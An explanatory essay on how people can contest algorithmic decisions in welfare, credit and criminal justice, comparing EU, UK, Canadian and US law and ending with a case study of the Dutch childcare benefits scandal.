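# Contesting algorithmic decisions in welfare, credit and criminal justice

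## What does it mean to contest an algorithmic decision?

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that a computer makes or substantially shapes using fixed rules, a statistical model or a generative model. Public bodies use such decisions to set benefits and allege debts, lenders to refuse loans, and courts to inform sentences. Contestability is the affected person's practical ability to have the decision reconsidered and, if it is wrong, changed. The problem is older than machine learning. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the 1960s, when banks and government offices adopted mainframe computers and US lawmakers responded by giving people the right to see their own credit files and government records.

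"Substantially shapes" covers a wide range of decisions, including some that a human signs. Landau and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who may approve only applicants with credit scores above 580. When an applicant scores exactly 580, the officer writes and signs the refusal but has no discretion over it.

### What a person can dispute

Suppose a woman who has lost her job applies for food stamps, the US benefit for buying groceries, and the state's computer system refuses her. The letter says that unemployed adults without children get three months of help and that she has used hers. The rule is real, and the law professor Danielle Citron used it in *Technological Due Process* (2008) to show how policy goes wrong when it is turned into software. The limit then had six exceptions, which referred to further exceptions, and Citron warned that programmers might be tempted to code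 the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

The woman might object to different things. The state's file may be wrong and omit the child who lives with her. The file may be right, but the program may have counted one month twice. Or the facts and the arithmetic may both be right, but the program's rule may be unlawful because it lacks an exception that the law gives her. Something close to this last problem happened in Colorado, where the state's benefits system applied income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, in breach of federal and state law.

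Suppose instead that the state holds up her claim because a model has rated it a likely fraud. She could then argue that the model is unsuitable because it learned from biased or irrelevant data, or because it measures something other than what matters under the law. She could also object to the use of automation at all, arguing that a question like hers needs a person's judgment.

These disputes require different evidence. If the file is wrong, she probably has a birth certificate at home that proves it. For almost everything else, the agency or the company that built the software has the proof.

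### Fixed rules, risk scores and generative models

In a system of fixed rules, programmers translate a policy into a table of conditions, and the software applies the table to the facts. Everyone in the same position gets the same answer, so a coding mistake recurs in every similar case. Someone who can read the code alongside the statute can prove the mistake, but a systems analyst in Denver told Citron that deciphering Colorado's code would be slow and expensive even if the state published it.

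A risk score estimates from past cases how likely a person is to do something, such as default or commit fraud. Landau and colleagues point out that a probabilistic tool produces some errors even when everyone has done everything perfectly. A person affected by such an error gains little by attacking the model. She has to show that her own circumstances, including those the model leaves out, meet the legal test. Landau and colleagues insist on her right to do so. If the legal test is whether a treatment is medically necessary, they say the factors in the software cannot be the only way to prove it.

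A generative model produces text, such as a summary of a claimant's file or a draft refusal letter. Its mistakes are missing or invented facts in otherwise fluent prose. Two runs on the same file can also differ in wording and sometimes in substance. This is hard to reconcile with another of Landau and colleagues' conditions, that the same inputs must produce the same output when someone later challenges the decision.

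### Explanation, recourse and oversight

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, distinguishes contesting a decision from getting an explanation of it, though people often treat the two as the same. An explanation gives the reasons for the decision, and the organization chooses what to include. In a contest, the affected person directs an inquiry into whether the decision was correct. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 has received a limited explanation, but she cannot check the number or offer evidence against it.

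Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a better result next time. An adviser might tell the food stamp claimant that she would qualify again if she found part-time work. That may be good advice, but it treats the refusal as correct. If an exception covered her all along, she didn't need to change anything. A counterfactual explanation, which states what changes in her data would have changed the output, can help with either recourse or contesting the decision. It might show her what to do next or reveal that a false entry in her file decided the case.

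Routine human oversight also differs from contestation. An official who checks a sample of refusals may well catch an error, but the official chooses the cases and the questions, and the claimant may never hear about the check. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019), in *Designing for Contestation*, make a related distinction between tools that let expert users probe and correct a model and arrangements that let the subject of a decision appeal it. An agency can have many such tools without offering any way to appeal.

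### The chain of conditions

An effective challenge depends on seven conditions: notice, reasons, access to the evidence, an affordable way to bring the challenge, a reviewer with power to change the result, protection while the challenge is pending, and correction of the same fault in other cases.

People can't contest a decision they don't know about. Citron describes a federal system for tracing parents who owe child support that misidentified some people. Some of them lost part of their wages and had their credit damaged without prior notice. Notice should also disclose that a computer was involved, or the claimant will argue with a caseworker about facts when the fault is in the code. Landau and colleagues also want public notice before an agency adopts a system, so that people can object before it harms anyone.

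A person who knows the reasons for a decision knows what to rebut. Colorado's benefits system issued hundreds of thousands of incorrect determinations and calculations after its launch in September 2004, and it kept no audit trail of the facts and rules behind each one. Recipients could not readily tell whether they had lost benefits because of a mistaken fact or a rule mistranslated into code, which they would need different arguments to contest.

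Access to the evidence lets a person contesting a decision test the reasons given for it. In Houston, the school district used a private company's statistical model to rate teachers and dismissed some of them partly because of the results. The company treated its source code and method as trade secrets. Lyons and colleagues recount that twelve teachers and their union persuaded a federal court in 2017 that they had no meaningful way to challenge the dismissals without more information.

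Stewart tried to measure how much access to evidence matters, using 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025. Among the cases that had ended, challengers with at least partial access succeeded in 101 of 109, while those with none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart says this gap is almost certainly due to selection and makes no causal claim. Another reason for caution is that, in borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. Well-argued cases therefore tended to be counted as having access. The Houston dispute is probably better evidence for this condition than these success rates are.

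A formal right of appeal does little for someone who cannot use it. Landau and colleagues list the ordinary obstacles: people cannot pay for a lawyer, free legal services are overstretched, forms are confusing, and appealing takes hours away from work or from caring for someone. Challenging a decision that involves software adds the cost of an expert.

A person contesting a decision needs a reviewer who is able and willing to reach a different result. Citron worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over contrary evidence. Courts usually disqualify a hearing officer for personal connections to a party, so an officer who believes that computers don't make mistakes still counts as "impartial" in law. The power to change the result matters as much as open-mindedness. One of the failures in Stewart's taxonomy is the credit bureau that admits an error but doesn't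 correct the record.

Protection during a challenge usually means a stay, which is a rule or order that keeps the decision from taking effect until the challenge ends. Without one, a claimant may win only after she has been evicted. This risk of harm during the wait was central to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The Court reasoned that stopping welfare during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits", and that having to search for food and rent leaves less time to fight the agency.

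The last condition concerns other people subject to the same rule. If the food stamp claimant proves that the code lacks an exception, and the agency corrects only her file, the next person in her position gets the same refusal. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, therefore asks for remedies that fix both the outcome and the rule behind it. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* goes further and proposes forms of a group right to contest AI systems.

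### From *Goldberg* to a right to contest AI

Much of this chain predates the software. In *Goldberg*, New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice with reasons and let them send a written statement to a senior official. They could not appear in person or question witnesses until a hearing held after the payments had stopped. The U.S. Supreme Court held that constitutional due process required a hearing before the payments stopped. The recipient had to have adequate notice, a chance to present evidence orally and confront witnesses, and a lawyer if she could get one. The decision maker had to be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and give reasons. The Court did not require the state to pay for the lawyer, and it did not consider how one recipient's win should affect others.

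Justice Black dissented, objecting that the government would have to keep paying people money it did not owe them until the hearing was over. The majority accepted that the state could probably never recover such payments, but thought the danger of cutting off eligible people was worse.

Six years later the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) limited the principle. A state agency had concluded from medical reports that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled, and he wanted a hearing before his disability benefits stopped. The Court weighed three factors:

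- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, together with the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge, reasoning that disability benefits did not depend on financial need and that doctors' reports settled most cases better than oral testimony would. The Court acknowledged that people waited more than a year between losing their payments and getting a decision after a hearing. So American constitutional law promises a stay only when the balance favors one.

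Citron argues that this balance goes wrong when software makes the decision. Suppose an expert charges $50,000 to examine a benefits program, there is a one in ten chance of finding a serious fault, and a correct decision is worth $2,000 to each person the fault affects. For one claimant the expected gain is $200, and no court would order the examination. If the fault would affect 10,000 people, the expected gain is $2 million. A court that looks at a single case compares the expert's fee with the expected gain to one claimant, when it should compare the fee with the expected gain to everyone affected. These figures are made up to illustrate Citron's reasoning that once the code is fixed, applying the correction in later cases costs almost nothing. The larger gain depends on the agency fixing the code rather than only paying off the person who complained.

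Citron's other proposals would mostly take effect before anyone appeals. Vendors would release their systems' source code to the public, agencies would test the systems on hypothetical cases written by independent policy experts, and hearing officers would receive warnings about automation bias. Almada discussed "contestability by design" in a 2019 work on European data protection law. Lyons and colleagues quote Almada as saying that, at a minimum, designers should build a system so that users and third parties can effectively seek human intervention in a particular decision.

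In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued that US proposals had so far leaned too far towards system-wide measures taken in advance, and that people should also have an individual right to contest, modelled on due process. It seems right to have both, because an audit can find a model accurate overall and still miss that one claimant's file omits her child. She can get the file corrected on appeal, but this can happen without anyone examining the model.

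### Where a challenge can go

The first step is usually internal review, in which the body that made the decision reconsiders it. This suits simple errors, such as a wrong entry in a file. But Lyons and colleagues ask whether an algorithm would return the same answer if it also carried out the review.

In merits review, an independent tribunal reconsiders the facts, law and policy and can replace the original decision with its own. Judicial review is narrower, because a court examines whether the decision was lawful and, if it was not, normally sends the matter back to the original decision maker. Judicial review is therefore better suited to challenging an unlawful rule than a factual error such as a miscounted month. Courts may also expect people to use the agency's own review process first. Eldridge had skipped the agency's reconsideration stage, and the Supreme Court heard his case only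 because his constitutional claim was separate from the question of whether he was disabled.

According to an essay on Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, court remedies generally concern individuals rather than groups. The main way around this is a class action, which lets many people with the same complaint sue together and share the cost of lawyers and experts. A regulator or ombudsman can investigate a pattern that no single claimant could see, often at no charge to the claimant, although an ombudsman can usually only recommend changes.

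A public inquiry, such as an Australian royal commission, can question officials and ministers about why they adopted a system and what they knew of its faults, so it can consider whether the state should have automated the decision at all. It generally has no power to reverse an individual decision, so the woman refused food stamps would still need one of the other routes to get them back.

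## When does the law give a right to contest?

Two kinds of law can give a person the right to contest an algorithmic decision. The older kind grants an appeal against a certain type of decision, whether a person or a computer made it. A UK statute has let computers decide social security claims since 1998, and claimants refused by a computer can usually appeal to the same independent tribunal as those refused by an official. US food stamp law also gives refused applicants a hearing. The newer kind of law applies because a computer was involved in the decision. It matters most where no ordinary appeal exists, as when a bank refuses a loan, but it can also give benefits claimants information that an appeal would not.

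The table compares the main laws of the newer kind. It also includes two older doctrines, US due process and the English duty to inquire, because people can use them to challenge a public decision that an algorithm influenced.

| Law | Trigger | Duty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing, with a legal or similarly significant effect | Usually human intervention, a chance to express a view and a way to contest | Decisions in which a person takes a real part |
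| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest | The same, and ministers can redefine the key terms |
| English duty to inquire | A public body's decision, including one an official signs | The body must take reasonable steps to inform itself | A high threshold, and no fresh decision by the court |
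| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An adverse decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system | An explanation | No review of the decision |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A federal department's use of a system to make or support an administrative decision | Notice, an explanation and information about existing appeals | No new appeal |
| Council of Europe AI convention | AI use that affects human rights | States must provide remedies and enough information to contest | Depends on each state's own law |
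| US constitutional due process | Government taking away liberty or property | Notice and a hearing suited to the stakes | Private companies |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | An output that materially influences a consequential decision | Notice, correction of data and human review | Review only where commercially reasonable, and no private lawsuits |
| California's privacy regulations, from January 2027 | A business replacing or substantially replacing human decision-making | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or human appeal | Public agencies |

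The laws differ most in what triggers them. The GDPR and the UK and Californian rules depend on how little a human did. The Colorado and Canadian rules and the AI Act depend on what the machine contributed, so an organization can't avoid them just by having a person sign off on the decision. Only US due process offers anything like a stay, and only when the *Mathews* balancing test favors one. None of the rights in the table obliges an organization to correct the same fault in other people's cases.

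### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the EU since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Losing a benefit is a legal effect, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. The article works much like a ban, although it is worded as a right. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* describes the version the UK inherited as "largely prohibiting" such decisions.

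There are three exceptions. An organization may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

The person's rights depend on which exception applies. If an organization, such as a lender, relies on the contract or consent exception, the GDPR requires it to at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A welfare agency will normally rely on a law instead. Article 22 requires that law to contain suitable safeguards but doesn't list them. The GDPR's preamble mentions the same three rights and an explanation, but it only guides interpretation, so a benefits claimant has to look for her minimum rights in her own country's legislation.

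The right to contest is also fairly minimal. The human intervention is only an internal review, and Article 22 doesn't set a deadline for it or require the reviewer to be independent. If the organization ignores a claimant, she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court, but those bodies will mainly consider whether the organization broke data protection law. They won't necessarily decide whether she should have received the benefit.

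In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new wording would replace the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with rules on when organizations may make one. It would also let a company use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The Commission proposed its changes to the AI Act in a separate bill, which became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). That regulation amends the AI Act and the EU's aviation and machinery rules, but not the GDPR.

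### The UK's replacement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The safeguards in the new Articles 22A to 22D have applied since 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. The new articles are not retroactive, so they don't help someone who was refused by an automated system in January 2026.

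The UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Article 22C requires the organization to give the person information about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

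This is better for a benefits claimant than the EU wording in one respect, because the four safeguards apply whether the organization relies on a contract, consent or a statute. But "information about" a decision may fall well short of the reasons for it. Article 22C also does not specify who should hear the challenge, how soon, or whether the decision takes effect in the meantime.

Article 22B stays closer to the old ban for sensitive data. An organization can fully automate a significant decision that uses such data only if the person has explicitly consented, or if the decision both meets a test of substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorized by law. This could matter a good deal in disability benefits, where the evidence is mostly medical. Separate rules for law enforcement, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018),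 use the same test of human involvement but cover only decisions with an adverse effect.

Whether the rules apply depends largely on whether human involvement in a decision is "meaningful". Article 22D lets a minister specify what does or does not count as meaningful, and add to the safeguards, through regulations that Parliament must approve. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has consulted on new guidance. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that a decision falls outside the rules only if a person plays an active rather than a token part in it.

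The organization is better placed than the claimant to know how much its staff contributed to a decision, but organizations also get this wrong. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers told the ICO their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that humans were often not meaningfully involved. An employer that made this mistake would see no reason to tell a rejected applicant that she could contest the decision under Article 22C.

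### When an official formally decides

Article 22C does not apply when an official takes a meaningful part in the decision, even if the official relies heavily on a machine's recommendation. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an older duty in English public law helps to fill this gap.

The duty comes from a dispute about schools. The council in Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils before the school year began. The Secretary of State doubted that it could do so in time, partly because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and he ordered it to carry out the original plan. He had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers. Lord Diplock,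 one of the judges in the House of Lords, considered whether the Secretary of State had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information", a phrase that *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* quotes. He concluded that the Secretary of State had not.

Huq applies the second half of that test to software. If an AI recommendation materially influences a decision, the official's reasonable inquiry should cover whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the claimant's circumstances. How much inquiry is enough would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. If a council bought a model trained on working-age tenants and used it to assess pensioners' need for care without asking whether it worked for them, the council would have a hard time showing that it had informed itself properly.

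The courts have limited the duty, though. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that it is primarily for the public body to decide what to investigate. A court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, not merely because more inquiries would have been sensible. An authority that ran a mediocre test of its software might well meet this standard, even if a statistician would have wanted a better test.

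The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that such a lenient standard is adequate where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central information about the system's reliability becomes. Their disagreement matters most when an authority has made some inquiries but not enough. If it made none, a claimant has a reasonable case on either view.

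The nearest precedent is probably a 2020 Court of Appeal ruling that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court based that finding on a statutory equality duty, so the ruling supports Huq's argument but does not settle it.

A claimant has to find out that software influenced the decision and bring a court case soon afterwards. Even if she succeeds, she would normally win only a fresh decision by the same authority. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them and called the law "patchy and confused". The committee wants a dedicated AI statute and a new regulator.

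### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part. Article 86 lets a person ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an organization bases the decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. These are the systems listed in Annex III, except for safety components of critical infrastructure. The list includes AI for deciding eligibility for public benefits, assessing creditworthiness and helping judges apply the law.

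An organization can comply fully with Article 86 of the AI Act and leave a wrong decision in place, because the article requires it to explain the decision but not to reconsider it, accept new evidence or delay its effects. The explanation is useful mainly to someone who already has a right to appeal. A claimant who learns that the system treated a one-off payment as regular income can take that to a tribunal if one is available, but otherwise she may be unable to get the decision changed. The Act also lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, but that authority enforces the Act and doesn't award benefits.

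Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. A regulation widely known as the AI Omnibus took effect a few days earlier and postponed most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. According to its preamble, the reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. The postponed rules are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and for Annex III systems they now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the AI Omnibus neither amended nor postponed it.

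Article 86 may not yet help claimants much in practice. It covers high-risk systems, but the rule that classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk is among those postponed. The Act also exempts operators of systems already in service before the postponed date, unless the design changes significantly from that date on, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, these rules mean that a welfare agency could launch a scoring model in 2027 and owe nobody an explanation under Article 86 until August 2030. A court might read the article more generously, since the legislators did not postpone the date on which Article 86 itself takes effect.

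The AI Omnibus strengthened one indirect route to contesting a decision: equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights can now obtain documentation about an AI system through the market surveillance authority. That authority must request the documentation from the system's developer or user where necessary. A claimant can't demand these documents herself, but she may be able to interest an equality body in her case.

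### Canada and the Council of Europe

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a set of Treasury Board instructions to federal departments, took effect in 2019. It covers systems that make administrative decisions and systems that only support an official's decision. Before using one, a department completes an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels according to its likely effects. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision.

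The directive requires departments to give notice that they are using automation, explain their decisions and tell people about any recourse for challenging them. If a benefits statute provides an appeal, the department has to point it out, but the directive doesn't create an appeal where there is none. It also doesn't bind provinces, lenders or courts.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Its article on remedies comes closer than Article 86 to what a claimant needs. States that join must ensure accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems. They must take measures to give affected people enough information to contest decisions that an AI system made or "substantially informed" and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself. They must also give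 people an effective way to complain to the authorities.

The convention's wording would cover an official who signs what a machine recommends. But a claimant can't normally use the convention to demand a hearing from her benefits office, because it binds the states that ratify it and lets them decide how to carry it out. Its duties on remedies extend only as far as a state's existing international obligations require and its legal system allows. States also have more freedom in how they deal with private companies than with public bodies.

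### Due process and state laws in the United States

The US Constitution protects people against government decisions that take away liberty or property without due process. This protection applies no matter how much of the decision a computer made. A person already receiving welfare has a property interest in it, which is why the recipients in *Goldberg* won a hearing. The Supreme Court has never settled whether a first-time applicant has such an interest, so her right to a hearing may come only from the benefits statute. Due process gives no right to contest a private lender's decision.

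Colorado tried to cover private decisions too. Its AI Act of 2024 required developers and users of high-risk systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The replacement will cover decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

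The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies broadly. It covers decisions about matters such as credit, jobs, housing or public benefits when a system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organization must explain in plain language what the system did and how the person can exercise her rights. She can have false personal data corrected and ask for a human review.

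The act also defines that review unusually well. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and understand the main factors behind the output, and must not default to that output.

The act has large gaps, however. An organization has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correct data does not extend to predictions or scores, so a person can correct the wrong income in her file but can't demand a correction to the risk score itself. The act excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology. It lists public benefits among the decisions it covers but places the duties on persons "doing business in Colorado", and it is unclear whether that includes state agencies.

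Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, and usually has to give violators 60 days to fix a violation before going to court. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee, so the department probably can't do much about individual complaints.

California's privacy regulator finished its own rules in September 2025, and businesses that already use automation for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement exempts a decision only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Businesses must give notice before using the technology, provide information about it on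 request and, with exceptions, let consumers opt out. One exception lets a business refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The rules don't apply to government agencies, and they exempt much of the personal data covered by federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws.

### Two refusals

Suppose a man applies for help with his rent. A program compares his reported income with a limit and sends him a refusal that nobody has read.

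In the UK, Article 22C applies. He can ask for a human to intervene, and if the benefit carries an ordinary appeal, he should use that too, because a tribunal can replace the decision. In an EU country, he should find the national law that authorized the automation and check its safeguards. If there is no such law and no other exception applies, the agency had no right to fully automate the decision. A Canadian federal department would have to tell him about any existing appeal. In the United States, his best route is probably the hearing under the benefit's own statute. California's rules don't cover the agency, and Colorado's may not cover it either.

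Now suppose the program gives him a fraud score of 0.81. An official sees the score and a red band, but not the man's file or what the score is based on, and signs the refusal. Canada's directive still applies, because it covers systems that support a decision. The American right to a hearing also still applies. Under Colorado's act, the score would count as a material influence, but the exclusion for fraud prevention might defeat his claim. If a landlord in California had refused him a lease in the same way, the state's rules would treat the decision as automated, because nobody analyzed any other information.

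Under the EU's Article 22, he can argue that the signature was a formality and the decision was solely automated. A ruling by the EU's top court helps him, because it treated a credit score as an automated decision where lenders draw strongly on it. In the UK, he is entitled to the safeguards in Article 22C if the official's involvement was not meaningful. If the agency insists that it was, he can ask what the official knew about the score before relying on it.

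## Why did objections and appeals fail in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal could object to a decision and then appeal to a court, and many did both and lost. Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraudulently claiming childcare allowance and told them to pay all of it back, often tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

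The allowance covers between a third and 96% of an approved hourly rate for childcare, depending on a family's income and number of children, and the parents pay the rest. The tax authority's benefits office paid the allowance first and checked afterwards. A family could therefore spend a year's allowance on childcare before the office decided that the family had never been entitled to any of it.

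### How the benefits office chose whom to check

From 2013 the office used a risk classification model trained on past applications to predict which ones were likely to contain errors. It gave applications a risk score between 0 and 1, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Its inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these staff got no information about why an application had scored highly. Because an employee made the final decision, a right that covers only fully automated decisions might not have helped the parents.

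The tax authority also kept a blacklist, the *Fraude Signalering Voorziening* (FSV). Staff used it from 2013 to 2020 to record people they suspected of fraud, sometimes on very little evidence, and it grew to more than 270,000 names. People generally didn't know they were on it, so they couldn't ask anyone to correct an entry.

The best-known cases began with a manual investigation of a whole group. In 2013, after news reports about organized benefit fraud by Bulgarian migrants, the authority set up a team called CAF to pursue childcare agencies and others it suspected of helping people commit fraud. If CAF suspected an agency, it often treated all the agency's customers as suspects. Officials assumed that 80% of these customers were fraudulent, but the authority had no figures to support this.

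### From a stopped payment to the highest court

A composite example is a mother who used Dadim, a childminding agency in Eindhoven. What happens to her is typical of the agency's customers. Local officials had passed on suspicions about Dadim in 2011. A judge found no fraud in 2012, and neither did investigators who visited sixteen of its childminders in November 2013. In April 2014 the tax authority still classified 317 of Dadim's customers as fraudsters. Almost all had dual nationality.

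The mother's payments stop. The benefits office asks her for contracts, invoices and bank statements but doesn't tell her about the investigation into Dadim. She sends what she has. The office replies that her evidence is inadequate but doesn't say what is missing. It then sets her allowance at zero and demands back what it has already paid.

A parent whose childcare allowance is stopped can lodge an objection, the Dutch form of internal review. The law gives the benefits office a matter of weeks to decide, but many Dadim parents waited more than a year. An objection does not in itself suspend a decision under Dutch administrative law, so the parent has no allowance in the meantime and may have to give up her job to look after her child. An employee who handled objections from 2014 to 2016 later wrote to parliament that the office had treated parents unfairly and without a sound legal basis.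 He had told his supervisor so several times, but nothing had changed.

The office could also label a parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence (*Opzet/Grove Schuld*, or O/GS). Normally, people who owed money repaid what they could afford for two years, and then the office stopped collecting the rest. Parents with the O/GS label could not get this arrangement. A 2016 internal memo recommended applying the label automatically to anyone with a childcare allowance debt above €3,000. When the state secretary for finance released the memo in 2020, she said it was unclear whether staff had followed it.

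The mother then appeals to a district court, where the judge considers whether she met the conditions for the allowance. The burden of proof is on her, so any gap in her paperwork counts against her. How the office came to suspect her hardly matters to the judge's decision, and the papers that would show it may be missing from the file the office sends to court. Her last appeal is to the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation and includes the country's highest general administrative court.

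### How a small shortfall cost the whole allowance

The Council of State would probably have ruled against her too if she could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs. Under the strict reading of the law, a parent who could not show this had no right to any allowance. The benefits act of 2005 also required claimants to repay the amount to be recovered "in its entirety" and had no hardship clause.

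Suppose a parent's childcare cost €12,000 in a year and the allowance was €10,000, leaving her to pay €2,000. If she could prove that she had paid €1,500, then on the strict reading she would owe the state the full €10,000 because of the €500 shortfall.

Politicians had known about this problem for years. An earlier agency, De Appelbloesem, had claimed allowances for its customers without telling them that they had to pay part of the cost. Its director received a prison sentence for forgery and fraud, and the tax authority billed the parents. In November 2010 the House of Representatives voted to recover money from fraudulent agencies and not from parents who had acted in good faith. The responsible minister replied that the law did not allow this and that the parents should sue their agency. The parents took the tax authority to court several times, and the Council of State confirmed that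 they had to repay.

On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position, although the wording of the law had not changed. A parent who had paid part of her share was now entitled to a proportionate part of the allowance, and the office had to consider whether full recovery was reasonable in her circumstances. The mother in the example, who has accounted for €11,500 of the €12,000, would keep about €9,583 of the allowance and owe about €417, before any reduction for her circumstances.

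In November 2021 the court published a review of its own conduct, acknowledging that it had kept to its all-or-nothing reading of the law for too long and had failed to give parents the protection they needed. The district courts also reviewed their conduct and concluded that they had followed the strict reading for too long. Some district judges had tried to reach a milder result, but their rulings were overturned on appeal. When the court reversed its position in 2019, it found a milder reading in the same statute, which is good evidence that the strict reading had been a choice.

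### How much of the harm came from the model?

The model influenced whom the office checked, but it didn't determine how much anyone owed. A fair check would have cleared a mother whose papers were complete, even if the model had picked her out. If she was €500 short, the strict rule would have left her with the €10,000 debt however she had been selected.

The model could still make the rule's effects discriminatory. Suppose one in ten parents of each nationality has a small shortfall, and staff check foreign parents twice as often as Dutch ones. Foreign parents would then lose their whole allowance at twice the rate, even if every check were accurate.

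Officials were responsible for much of the rest. They chose Dadim, treated all its customers as suspects, failed to say which documents were missing and refused payment plans. Early estimates suggested that group investigations like the one into Dadim had harmed about 2,200 families, and that strict treatment of small mistakes, such as a missing signature, had harmed about 8,000 parents. Both figures are too low for the whole scandal, but they suggest that much of the harm would have happened without the model. An explanation of the model would have been little help to the Dadim parents, because officials had selected them.

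### What broke the pattern

In March 2017 the Council of State ruled for one of the Dadim parents. After reading the ruling, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority's conduct was reprehensible and recommended that it compensate the parents. Her superiors ignored the memo. The ruling had corrected one decision, and nothing obliged the authority to apply it to the other parents. Australia's Robodebt scheme also continued after losing individual cases.

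The National Ombudsman's August 2017 report on 232 of the Dadim parents, *No power play, but fair play*, strongly criticized the authority and recommended compensation. The recommendation was not binding, and the parents were still waiting for compensation two years later.

The lawyer Eva González Pérez, whose husband had run Dadim, represented many of its customers and could see that their cases had the same faults. RTL Nieuws and the newspaper *Trouw* made the affair public in September 2018. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking ministers for facts and documents, and Leijten's Socialist Party collected 280 complaints from parents. Unlike an individual parent, the lawyer, journalists and politicians could combine evidence from many cases and put pressure on ministers.

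A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public in late 2020. Palmen, whose memo had finally become public that October, also testified. In December the committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. The cabinet resigned a month later. In February 2024, a broader parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy reported that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and the law, and warned that it could happen again.

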